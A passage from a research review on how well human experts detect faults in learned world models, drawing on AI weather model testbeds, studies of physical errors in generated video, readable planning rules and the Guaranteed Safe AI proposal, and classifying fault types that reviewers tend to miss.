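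Without a list of a model's true faults, no one can measure what share of them forecasters find. When forecasters don't mention a problem, the model may be free of it or they may have overlooked it. Some physical faults, such as a slow drift in the total amount of water, show up only in tests designed to find them.

The testbed's ratings have further limits. An average of 5.8 can be used to rank a model but doesn't identify its faults. The comments do identify faults, but the 2024 report summarizes them without counting them, so we don't know how many people noticed the missing troughs. People who rate forecasts on the same morning also see the same weather, and the 2025 schedule allowed about 20 mornings of evaluation, so even hundreds of ratings would describe only about 20 days. Participants rated forecasts before discussing them, but they had heard each other's criticisms by the next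 morning. If one person pointed out smoothing on Tuesday, others may have been looking for it on Wednesday. This would make their reports less independent, and capture-recapture estimates require independent reports.

The 2025 experiment also included a model that might avoid the blurring. Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Gen produces 64 different forecasts of the same period, each meant to be a plausible outcome, so it doesn't have to blend possible outcomes into one forecast. But the plan was for participants to look at the average of those forecasts and the spread between them. Averaging many forecasts smooths out detail even when each one is sharp, so those maps could not show whether the individual forecasts had realistic detail.

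### What forecasters look at when they judge a model

Surveys have asked forecasters about AI tools more generally. In *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters. Each explored a new AI product that predicted either severe hail or storm type. Both products worked from the output of other forecasts, so neither was an AI weather model.

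Before the interview, the forecasters rated 20 kinds of information or features as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for learning a new tool and once for using it at work. The list included how well the tool's forecasts match observations, how it behaved in past cases, when and why it fails, what data it learned from and how much each input affects the result. During the interview, they thought aloud as they read about the product, and sorted what they read by whether it raised or lowered their trust. Cains and colleagues conclude that forecasters come to trust a tool over time. This supports DWD's decision to give forecasters six months with AICON, and suggests that a few mornings at a testbed may capture first impressions more than settled judgement.

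In another survey, participants in the 2021 testbed experiment described how they judged machine-learning products. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* (Harrison, McGovern and colleagues, 2025) reports few differences from how they judged other products. But forecasters, researchers and academics differed notably over which factors mattered most for a new product's success in daily use. An average rating across these groups could therefore hide disagreement, and publishing the forecasters' ratings separately would make the results much more informative about domain experts.

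Forecasters may also trust a model because its forecasts are steady, even if it has faults. Göcke and colleagues point out that a steadier forecast can seem more trustworthy and help people make decisions. They measured steadiness with a "flip-flop index", which takes successive forecasts for the same moment and adds up the size of every move away from the eventual answer. If the answer is 10 mm of rain and successive forecasts are 4, 7, 5 and 9 mm, the index is 2, because only the change from 7 to 5 goes the wrong way. AICON had a lower index than ICON for wind, humidity, pressure and rain. However, a smooth forecast has fewer details to change, so some of that steadiness could come from the same fault that makes storms too weak.

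### Making the reviews more rigorous

Meteorologists know that expert opinion needs better methods. A June 2025 workshop at the University of Reading included a talk by Maxime Taillardat on making subjective evaluation objective, listed in the Centre for Mathematics of Planet Earth's *Ver-AI 2025 Workshop on Verification of AI-Based Meteorological Forecasts*. The testbed already has some useful safeguards, such as hidden names and independent ratings.

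The testbed's organizers could easily ask about specific defects as well as overall quality. Participants could mark where a trough is missing or a wind maximum is too weak, and organizers could count how many people marked each defect. Organizers could also plant a known fault by blurring a conventional forecast by a measured amount and showing it to one group with its name hidden, while another group rates the original. The difference between the groups would show how much blurring people notice and how much it lowers their ratings. This test would measure recall for only one kind of fault, but it would help separate a dislike of smooth maps from a dislike of AI.

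## Does it help if the world model's states or rules can be read?

The Tug of War players and the weather forecasters could read the states their models predicted, but not the rules that produced them, because the models were neural networks, which have no written rules. Some world models don't have readable states, while others consist entirely of rules that a person can read line by line. Readable states help, since a player can't object to a base regaining health without seeing its health. The evidence on readable rules is more mixed. People can easily correct a rule once they find an error in it, but they are bad at working out what a set of rules allows.

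### States with no set meaning

DeepMind's MuZero learned to play chess, Go, shogi and Atari games without being given their rules. Like the Tug of War agent, it plans with a learned transition function, but each of its states is a latent state, a long list of numbers with no set meaning. Training only requires these numbers to lead to good predictions of the rewards, the eventual result and the moves worth considering, so no number has to represent, for example, the position of a knight.

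A chess master could question MuZero's moves or its estimate of who is winning, but could not check whether a piece had vanished from a predicted position. MuZero may not predict positions in the ordinary sense. The same difficulty arises in robotics, where *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists latent-space models as one of the main types of world model, alongside models that generate video and models that reconstruct scenes in 3D.

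Some latent models come with a decoder, a network that turns the numbers in the latent state into a picture. A reviewer can look for errors in the picture, but planning usually runs on the numbers. A decoder trained on few pictures of damaged bases might draw an intact base even though the latent state correctly records the damage, and the reviewer would blame the wrong part of the system. A decoder could also draw a sensible picture from a latent state that contains an error.

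### How well people spot physical errors in video

Reviewers need no training to see a cup pass through a table. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people notice such errors. The researchers took many real clips and gave five video generators the first frame and a caption from each. They kept the cases in which the generated versions had clear physical glitches. Sixteen untrained viewers then watched a random mix of clips, half real and half generated, and judged whether each looked physically realistic.

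The researchers scored the viewers with Youden's J, which here is the share of real clips judged realistic minus the share of generated clips judged realistic. Depending on the generator, J was 25 to 37 percentage points for third-person clips and 48 to 62 points for first-person clips of kitchen tasks.

If viewers wrongly flagged 10% of the real clips, a J of 25 points would mean they flagged only 35% of the clips with glitches. Zhang and colleagues describe the detection as reliable, which seems generous for the third-person clips, since the researchers had selected clips with clear errors. But viewers were told to call a clip realistic unless they saw a clear glitch, which probably made them more cautious.

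The design may also have made the task too easy. All the clips without glitches were real and all the clips with glitches were generated, so a viewer could have scored well by flagging anything that looked artificial. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) tested that skill. Participants recognized 79% of clips that a model had animated from a still image, but 43% of clips generated from text alone. They also mistook 36% of real clips for AI, so they labeled text-generated clips as AI only seven percentage points more often than real ones. The clips in *Physion-Eval* all started from a still image, the kind that people recognized most easily. Adding generated clips without glitches would show how much of the viewers' success came from noticing faulty physics.

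People may also look harder in an experiment than they would at work. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 people and concluded that just knowing a video might be AI-generated can lead people to search for anomalies instead of watching passively.

Zhang and colleagues also recruited 90 annotators with degrees in science or engineering and gave them six training sessions. Two annotators marked each generated video separately, with slow-motion playback, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. The annotators recorded when each error happened, its type and why it was an error. They found at least one error in 83% of the third-person videos and 94% of the first-person ones. The generators date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. We can't tell from these figures how much training helps people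 find errors, because the annotators and the untrained viewers did different tasks, and the annotators' task included no real clips, which would have revealed false alarms.

Detailed reports like these can be used to test automatic checkers. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that combines a language model with tools for tracking objects and measuring their motion. It accounted for 228 of the 304 flaws that people had described in 149 clips, a recall of 75%. The same underlying model, asked directly, accounted for 222. The researchers had used these clips during development and measured only recall, so the result gives little evidence of how the checker would perform on new clips or how many false alarms it would raise.

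### Whether good-looking video responds correctly to actions

A planner needs a world model to show what a particular action would lead to, which is a stricter requirement than producing a believable video. Shang and colleagues compared 14 models on tasks for a two-armed robot. They combined 16 automatic measures of video quality into one score and had 70 people rate videos from the models. The combined score closely tracked people's ratings (r = 0.825) but was only weakly related to how often a robot succeeded when it followed plans derived from the model (r = 0.360). However, they tested only six models as planners. If the second correlation is based on those six, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.91, which is too wide to tell whether the score predicts planning success.

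People gave their highest ratings, including for physical realism, to two general-purpose video models, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6. On a 0-to-1 scale of how closely the robot arm's path matched the recorded one, their videos scored only 0.12, compared with 0.48 for CtrlWorld, a model built for robots. This comparison is a little unfair, because CtrlWorld received the robot's actions while the other two worked from a written instruction, which an arm can carry out along many paths. But it does show that a viewer's rating leaves out whether the arm responded correctly to its command. To judge that, a reviewer has to know which command the arm received and what that command should do.

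One of the 16 measures, "action following", scores how much a model's videos differ across three different instructions. Despite its name, it doesn't check whether each video follows its instruction, so a model that responded wrongly in three different ways could score well.

*World-in-World* (2025) tested models in four interactive environments and found that good visuals did not guarantee success at a task, and that controllability mattered more. *WorldGym* (2025) reports that the usual video metrics don't capture how well a model responds to fine-grained actions. It replayed recorded robot actions through its model and compared the result with the real video. A domain expert could review the same pairs side by side, which would make a wrong response to an action much easier to see.

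Even then, some faults can't be seen in any single clip. Shang and colleagues ran robot control programs inside two world models, and success rates were higher in both than in a conventional simulator. Part of the gap may come from the AI model that judged success in the videos. But *VLAW* (2026) reports that world models fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations tend to be too optimistic. If such a model shows a robot picking up a bottle that the real robot would have dropped, the video may contain no physical error. A reviewer would notice the fault only by comparing many predictions with what really happened.

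### Why one safety proposal wants models that experts can audit

If a world model were written out as rules, an expert could look for the conditions under which the bottle slips. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes auditable world models part of a general plan for AI safety with three components. The world model predicts how an AI system's outputs affect the world, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

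Such a proof applies only to the world model. If a Tug of War model wrongly let bases heal, a verifier could correctly prove that a base survives in the model, even though the real base might fall. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank ways of building world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions remain implicit in the training data and the system's design |
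| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models from science |
| 3 | Causal models, perhaps produced with machine learning, that domain experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the safety specification has to hold in every possible world |

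A causal model shows which variables affect which others, and how, so an expert can question each link or point out a missing one. With a black-box simulator, an expert can only test examples, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that many learned models make wrong predictions with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. Written assumptions also make it easier to say where a model stops applying.

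They give a simple formula for how errors in the model weaken a proof. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier proves that a plan is safe for n steps. The plan should then be safe in reality with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 100 steps, an ε of 0.1% gives 90%, but an ε of 1% gives only 37%, so someone has to justify the value of ε. An expert audit can support a small value only if the experts would have found most of the errors. The ranking assumes they would have, because it assumes that each approach succeeds.

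Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to write down. A model can include its own uncertainty, and any other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, which a written model at least makes explicit. Human behaviour is especially hard to model, because an accurate model of it may not be readable. They suggest leaving it partly unspecified and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in a given set.

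### Can people check rules that they can read?

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can use readable rules to judge a robot's behaviour. They recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, which use mathematical logic to specify and check systems. None had experience of this task.

Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with a set of rules that the blue team's plans had to obey. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at particular times. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. They could answer yes, or they could answer no for one of two reasons: no plan could obey the rules, or some permitted plan would lose. To give an invented example, the rule "reach the flag within 20 steps" is not enough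 by itself, because it allows plans in which the robot runs into an opponent on the way.

Participants' average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but half the rule sets were valid, so always answering yes would have given about 50%.

The notation doesn't seem to explain the result. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but participants with that background were very confident whether or not they were right.

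People also tended to approve rules whether or not they were valid, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to consider every possible plan. In a safety review, this tendency to approve would let dangerous rules through.

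Siu told MIT News (2023) that these rule sets were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". The researchers also warn against applying the accuracy figure directly to real robots, because their participants had little practice and would have faced more serious consequences for mistakes in a real job.

Checking a rule in a world model is also a different task from working out everything a set of rules permits, and probably a much easier one. An expert who reads "marines beat immortals" only has to know whether it is true. Deciding whether the rules are complete is harder. A model might correctly describe every attack on a base but leave out whether health can rise, and the expert would have to work out what could happen as a result.

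Siu and colleagues recommend showing people examples along with the rules. Accuracy was higher in an earlier study they reanalysed, in which people judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants had training in logic and only two answers to choose from, so the comparison is loose.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further, so that users don't have to work with formulas at all. Users label examples of a robot's behaviour as acceptable or not, and answer questions in plain language when they can. Software discards every candidate rule that conflicts with a label. If each label ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 20 labels would narrow a million down to about one. The method is for specifying what a robot should do, but something similar might let a domain expert correct a world model by judging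 whether particular predictions are possible.

### Correcting models that language models write

Writing a world model by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers have asked language models to do it. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 41 actions for a household robot and two other planning problems. GPT-4 wrote them in PDDL, a standard planning language for listing what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. For example, a robot must be holding a block to put it down, and afterwards the block is on the table and the robot's hand is empty.

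Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors. Three were syntax errors and the other 56 were factual, such as a missing condition or effect. For instance, GPT-4's rules did not account for an object having something stacked on top of it when the robot tried to pick it up.

The errors were easy to fix. The researchers described the factual errors to GPT-4 in ordinary language, and it corrected all 56 after 59 messages. It needed a reminder for one correction and introduced a new error while making each of two others. A planning program then used the corrected models to find valid plans for 95% of the household tasks and all of the delivery tasks. This is an advantage over a neural network, which a developer still has to repair after being told about a healing base.

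Guan and colleagues did not study how to help users find errors. GPT-4 could translate the PDDL into plain language for people who didn't know the notation, but the students who searched for errors were experts in it. There was also no independent list of errors, so the share they found is unknown.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, give some reason to doubt that errors in a written world model are easy to find. They tested 16 language models on about 100 planning problems and found that most errors were missing conditions or effects. A reader can't spot these by checking each line, because every line may be true. In a preliminary test, human annotators and a language model looked for errors in the same written models. Their agreement was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low figure may partly reflect the weakness of the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which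 is now old.

Newer language models write world models that run without trouble but often differ from what a person would write. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues cite the guaranteed-safe proposal as one reason to want such models in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (November 2026). They gave each of five language models descriptions of nine simple games, three times per game, and compared the 135 resulting world models with reference models written by people.

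An automatic audit checked that each model ran and was consistent, for example that the probabilities of the possible outcomes added up to one. Of the 135 models, 134 passed, but only 28 of those matched their reference exactly. The average score was 0.366, where 1 is an exact match. The score falls when a model leaves out part of the reference or adds something the reference lacks, and additions were more common.

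In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid amounts that the description had ruled out, and its model grew to 101 states. Someone who knew the game could catch the invented bids by reading the model, though its length would make that slower. A planner would treat the invented bids as real options.

The other 106 models may still be correct, because two people might reasonably describe the same game in more or less detail, and the score penalizes such differences. Djaffal and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the disagreement, since the scores varied more between games than between language models. All 135 models passed an automated checklist of what each should contain, so the checklist did not help separate harmless differences from real faults. For the open-ended scenarios in their wider benchmark, the researchers had planned to have people label what each model must, may and must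 not include, but had not yet done so. As of late 2026, this part of the guaranteed-safe programme had automatic tests for whether a small model runs, but no evidence from people on whether it describes the right situation.

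## Which faults does expert review miss?

Domain experts probably miss most of the faults that leave each prediction looking reasonable on its own. Direct evidence is limited to the pilot sessions for the Tug of War experiment and one fault that none of the 32 players without the structured review found. Tests of AI weather models and other predictive models have found more faults that a person could hardly see by reading one prediction at a time. Most of those tests had no human reviewers, so they don't measure how often experts miss such faults.

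The table orders the faults by what a reviewer would have to compare to notice them.

| Fault | What the reviewer has to compare | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too small to notice | A prediction with the exact value it should have | Tug of War pilot sessions |
| Contradiction between branches | Two or more predictions from the same tree | One fault in the Tug of War experiment |
| In a branch that the display leaves out | Displayed predictions with hidden ones | Follows from how the display works |
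| Wrong response to a small change or a new situation | Several runs of the model | Tests of weather models, no reviewers |
| Incoherent map behind good answers | Many outputs with each other | Tests of other predictive models, no reviewers |
| Depends on something the expert can't perceive either | The model's inputs with the real world | Experiments on agents and on people doing tasks |

### Faults too small to notice

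Khanna and colleagues enlarged nine of their ten faults because pilot participants rarely found the subtle ones. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often people notice faults at their natural size.

Small faults may be very common. In one lost game, about a quarter of the predicted transitions matched the developers' rule about rising health, which counted any rise of more than five points. A script catches a rise of 80 points out of 2,000 as easily as a rise of 800, but on a health bar 50 pixels wide, the smaller rise would move the end of the bar by only two pixels.

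Even a reviewer who read every number would miss some small faults. Suppose the transition function overestimates the surviving marines by 0.3 on average, while luck gives the real number a standard deviation of two. The average error over n fights has a standard error of 2/√n, so the bias reaches two standard errors only after about 180 fights. Similarly, the slow loss of water in Pangu-Weather's forecasts would be invisible on any one map.

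### Contradictions between branches

The researchers left only one fault at its natural size, and a reviewer could find it only by comparing branches. This fault breaks the game's rule that troops in one of the two lanes never affect the other lane.

The tree for round 15 contains three predictions for round 17 that start from the same predicted state for round 16. In all three, the enemy buys three marine buildings in the top lane and the agent buys nothing there, so any differences in purchases are in the bottom lane. The three predicted top lanes should therefore be identical, but one has one fewer marine than the others.

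In symbols, let T_top be the part of the transition function's output that describes the top lane. Then

T_top(s, a, b) = T_top(s, a′, b′)

whenever a and a′ contain the same top-lane purchases, and b and b′ do too. Each of the three predictions could be correct by itself. To see the fault, a player has to look at all three, ignore the bottom lane, check that the top-lane purchases match, remember the rule and then count the marines.

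A player might also notice the missing marine but wrongly put it down to luck. Real fights involve chance, but the transition function always predicts the same outcome for the same input, so luck can't explain why its predictions for the same lane differ.

The one fault that nobody found may have been missed by chance, so it doesn't show that people can't find contradictions between branches. Players without the structured review earned 8% of the available points on average. If each of them had an 8% chance of finding any given fault, all 32 would miss a particular fault about 7% of the time, and at least one of the ten faults would go unfound about half the time. This calculation is rough because 8% is a share of points, and the share of people who noticed a fault at all could be higher.

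Each of the other two faults that required comparing branches was found by at least one person in the unstructured group. In one of them, the agent had a better than 99% chance of winning if it bought one marine building and a 0.1% chance if it bought two, a contrast the researchers had created by exaggerating a milder fault. People can evidently compare branches when the difference is glaring, so the missing marine may have gone unnoticed because it was only one. Showing some players a version with ten marines missing would help determine whether the obstacle was the small difference or the need to compare branches.

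At least one player in the structured group found the lane fault. The three predictions were in the same row of the display, so the rule about finishing each row may have helped.

### Faults in branches that nobody sees

The full search tree is a complete account of how the agent reached its decision, as Dodge and colleagues point out, but it is too large to display in a form people can follow. The experiment's display showed five of the 20 purchases the agent had searched: the top two, the median and the bottom two. That was about 20 of the roughly 3,200 predicted states in each tree.

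If a fault affects 1% of the states in a tree, a random sample of 20 states has only an 18% chance of including one of them. The experiment avoided this problem only because its trimmed trees contained all the listed faults.

Expert review with this display should be better at catching excessive optimism than excessive pessimism, because the faults themselves affect which purchases are shown. A fault that makes a poor purchase look good tends to lift it into the top two, where a reviewer can see it. If a fault makes a good purchase look mediocre, that purchase tends to fall among the 15 that stay hidden. The reviewer sees a sensible-looking choice at the top and has no reason to suspect that a better one is missing.

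Other branches don't exist because the agent discards purchases outside the top 20 without using the transition function to predict their results. Even the researchers didn't have these predictions. A player who thinks the agent should have bought a pylon can say so, but can't check whether the model predicts a pylon's effects correctly. An interface could let the player add that purchase and run the learned functions on it. The agent's developers did something similar when they reran the functions on mirrored states.

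### When tiny disturbances fail to grow

Some faults appear only when someone runs the model several times under slightly different conditions. The clearest example involves AI weather models and the butterfly effect, in which tiny disturbances rapidly grow into large differences in the weather.

The effect is stronger than ordinary sensitivity to the starting conditions. In a simple chaotic system, a small error doubles at a steady rate, so each halving of the initial error adds the same amount of forecasting time. In the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, so each halving adds less. If the first halving added a day, the second half a day, the third a quarter, and so on, the total gain could never exceed two days. This is why in theory there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather.

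In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly winds diverged between forecasts started from nearly identical states. The smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in two physics-based models, but in the AI models they trained, small disturbances grew at the same steady rate as larger ones. Tobias Selz and George Craig first reported this behaviour in Pangu-Weather in 2023.

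A forecaster can't notice this fault from a single forecast, because the forecast can still show plausible weather. Even a set of forecasts can look normal if the differences between their starting conditions are large, because AI and physics-based models then behave similarly.

### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues then trained models to run backwards, keeping the same network design and data but swapping input and output so that the model learned to predict yesterday's atmosphere from today's. They counted a model as skilful for as long as the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions about 5.5 km up stayed above 0.6. The forward model was skilful for 9.1 days and the backward one for 6.5.

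That is surprising because friction and mixing destroy information. Suppose mixing shrinks a small ripple in temperature tenfold every hour. Running the process backwards would make any ripple grow tenfold every hour, including ripples that are only errors in the starting data. An error one millionth the size of the original signal would grow as large as that signal in six hours. When the researchers ran the equations of a simplified system backwards, the results blew up almost at once.

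They trace both oddities to coarse training data. AI weather models learn from snapshots taken hours apart, on a grid that leaves out small features. The data therefore mostly lack the fast, small-scale motions that make errors grow quickly, so the model learns a smoother system in which errors grow slowly both forward and backward in time.

To test this, they used Lorenz 96, a standard set of equations that imitates the atmosphere with eight slow variables, each linked to 32 fast ones. Models trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast accurately, predicted the past and lacked the butterfly effect, as the AI weather models did. Models trained on all the variables at every time step behaved like the real equations, with rapid error growth and backward predictions that blew up. But their forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times as much error as those of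 the first group.

Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Its four separate networks step forward by 24, six, three and one hours, respectively. The 24-hour network was skilful for 9.3 days but lacked the butterfly effect, while the one-hour network showed something close to the effect but was skilful for only two days. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Lorenz 96, because the one-hour network needs 24 times as many steps to cover the same period and each step can add its own error. The one-hour network also generated more small-scale variation than the real data contain, and the researchers do not claim that it reproduces the true butterfly effect.

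The missing effect is also separate from the over-smooth forecasts that forecasters complained about. In Lorenz 96, networks trained to reduce squared error, which encourages smoothing, still reproduced rapid error growth when they had complete data. Some newer weather models produce sharp maps but lack this rapid error growth. A forecaster who sees that a model no longer blurs its maps could therefore still miss this fault.

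### Is it a fault at all?

Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that whether the missing behaviour is a defect depends on the model's purpose. They regard coarse training data as an advantage for predicting large weather systems days ahead, because the model learns the average effect of small motions without the errors those motions cause. Conventional modellers have long removed sound waves from their equations for a similar reason. But they regard the missing behaviour as a defect when the model is meant to represent how the atmosphere works, probably most serious in models that simulate the climate over long periods.

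They also warn that disagreement with a physics-based model doesn't prove that an AI model is wrong, since much of what scientists know about error growth comes from such models.

This seems right, and it matters for anyone who wants to use a learned world model to compare actions. A model that underestimates the effect of small changes can still be good enough for someone who only wants next week's weather, but it may be wrong about what a small intervention would do or how confident to be in a forecast.

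### Realistic totals and unrealistic processes

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) studied how energy moves between small and large motions in the atmosphere. They compared 50 forecasts from each of four AI models designed to produce a range of possible outcomes with the European weather centre's conventional ensemble.

GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3, the three models that learn entirely from data, had realistic amounts of energy at each scale, so their maps should look suitably detailed. But those amounts changed in the wrong way during the forecast. In the conventional model, small-scale energy fell over the five days, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a transfer to larger scales. GenCast and AIFS-ENS gained small-scale energy, and FourCastNet 3 showed little consistent change. In the fourth model, a version of the hybrid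 NeuralGCM, small-scale energy correctly fell but was too low.

All the forecasts started on one date in June 2021, so the results might differ in other weather. The measure is also indirect, because a scale can lose energy through damping as well as by passing it to other scales. Still, the study shows why a reviewer can't infer realistic processes from a realistic map.

*ExtremePhysBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, checks the relationships between variables during 820 heatwaves, cold spells, heavy rainfalls and tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025. For each event, it calculates up to 15 physical quantities, such as how strongly the winds concentrate moisture, from both the forecast and the reconstruction of the real weather. It converts each error E into a score of 100 × exp(−(E/S)²), where S is a fixed tolerance. A perfect match scores 100, and an error equal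 to the tolerance scores 37.

For the tropical cyclone Meari, two forecasts differed by at most 10% on each of 15 ordinary error measures, yet their average physics scores differed by 9.5 points. The size of that gap depends partly on the tolerances the designers chose. Among the models tested on cyclones, Aurora scored best on the circulation near the centre and GraphCast on the warm core that helps to sustain a storm.

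Forecasters already use charts of quantities such as moisture convergence, so they could probably see some of these problems if they had the right maps. But they may have little reason to ask for those maps. *WP-MIP* notes that evaluators are developing tests for properties that people usually take for granted in physics-based forecasts. Experts used to conventional models have had less practice checking properties that those models build in.

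### Storms stronger than any in the records

Reviewers also can't object to a bad forecast of a situation that hasn't arisen. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5 from the training data of an AI weather model and then tested it on category 5 storms. The model greatly underestimated their strength. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

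Researchers can use record-breaking weather to test a model without altering its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with the European centre's conventional model on record heat, cold and wind. The conventional model had smaller errors at almost every forecast range, and the AI models' errors were larger when the weather broke the record by a wider margin.

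A forecaster would easily recognize such an error after the event. To find it beforehand, someone has to construct a starting state that is possible but unprecedented and run the model on it. An expert could help choose that state, but might never come across one in six months of reviewing ordinary forecasts.

### Good answers from an incoherent map

The best-known example of a predictive model whose answers look right individually comes from a study of taxi routes by Vafa and colleagues (2024). A Manhattan taxi driver checking each turn the model suggested would have approved almost all of them, even though together the turns implied an impossible street map.

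Vafa and colleagues found the problem by comparing whole sets of continuations. Their first test uses two routes that end at the same junction with the same destination. The model should allow the same next turns after both, because the past route no longer matters. The second test uses routes that end at different places. Some continuation should be valid after one route but not the other, and the model should recognize the difference. The models trained on efficient routes did badly on both tests.

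To test whether a few random mistakes could explain the strange map, the researchers also added random errors to routes from the real street network and reconstructed a map from those. This map made far more sense than the model's.

To apply the first test by hand, a driver could ask for directions from the same corner after two different journeys. The experiment is simple, but few reviewers would think of it while the directions were good.

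Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) extended this line of work to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict accurately, and then trained it further to predict the force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have adapted easily, but the forces this one predicted did not follow those laws. It seemed to rely on rules of thumb that fitted particular cases. An astronomer who looked only at the predicted orbits would have found little wrong.

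Both studies show that a model can make correct predictions even when its representation of the world is incoherent, which limits what we can conclude from a review that finds nothing wrong. Neither study had human reviewers or required its model to choose between actions.

### Blind spots that the expert shares

Even a well-designed comparison fails if the expert can't perceive the relevant feature. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that can't tell certain situations apart. Its example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator without ambulances. The car can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from any other road, so it keeps driving when it should pull over.

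A blind spot is a state, as the agent perceives it, that matches at least one real situation in which the agent's action is unacceptable. An expert can therefore confirm a blind spot from one unacceptable action but can't rule one out from any number of acceptable ones. If 1% of the situations that look alike to a self-driving car contain an ambulance, and the car's action is unacceptable only in those, an expert who checks 50 situations at random has a 61% chance of seeing no problem. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 300 checks.

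Experts who demonstrate a task can miss even more, because they may never enter the situations where the agent would go wrong. In two simulated games, demonstrations sometimes failed to cover important errors.

The "expert" in those tests was a program that always knew the true state. Real experts have their own blind spots, and *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) takes these into account when deciding whether a human or an agent should be in control. *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration* (Ramakrishnan) describes the underlying problem as selective attention. The agent and the person each learn to attend to some features, and both may ignore a feature that seemed unimportant in the simulator.

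Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, deliberately created a human blind spot. They asked people to cook dishes from memory in a kitchen where salt and sugar were indistinguishable. People consistently made the same errors, along with ordinary slips such as forgetting an ingredient. The researchers' software could infer from the pattern of errors which feature people couldn't perceive. But it had to be given the true state and the correct action, so it could find a blind spot only with information from someone who didn't share it.

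Adding reviewers helps catch slips, because a second reviewer will often notice what the first overlooked through carelessness. It doesn't help with blind spots, where no reviewer can perceive the relevant feature. Capture-recapture wouldn't reveal blind spots either, because it estimates the number of missed faults from the overlap between reports, and faults that nobody can find don't affect that overlap.

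Tug of War contains a possible example. The agent's description counts the troops in each part of a lane but doesn't record how badly wounded they are. Four nearly dead marines therefore produce the same numbers as four fresh ones, although they should fare much worse in the next fight. The predicted states use the same counts, so a player reading the tree can't see the difference either. A player who watched the replay closely might notice it, but nobody has studied whether the omission causes serious errors.

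### What research on visual search suggests

Reviewers also miss things that are in plain view. The best evidence comes from studies of people who search images for a living and from experiments that imitate their work.

Rare targets are easier to miss. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The Tug of War trees had ten faults in about 40 displayed states, so this effect probably did little harm there. With a better model, reviewers might miss a larger share of the faults because there are fewer of them.

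Finding one target can make people miss another. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues (1990) added artificial nodules to chest X-rays and found that radiologists then detected fewer of the real abnormalities. Later eye-tracking studies suggest that people usually keep looking after they find something, so the misses may be due to something other than stopping early, such as divided attention.

People can also overlook an object because they are searching for something else. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules. Twenty didn't report the gorilla, which was 48 times the size of a typical nodule, though most of those 20 had looked directly at it. A weather forecaster checking the position of a front might overlook an absurd value elsewhere on the map.

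None of these three explanations appears to have been tested on people reviewing a learned world model. Khanna and colleagues came closest. They added labels to their review partly to encourage consistent searching, citing a survey of research on security screening, but they tested the labels only as part of the whole package.

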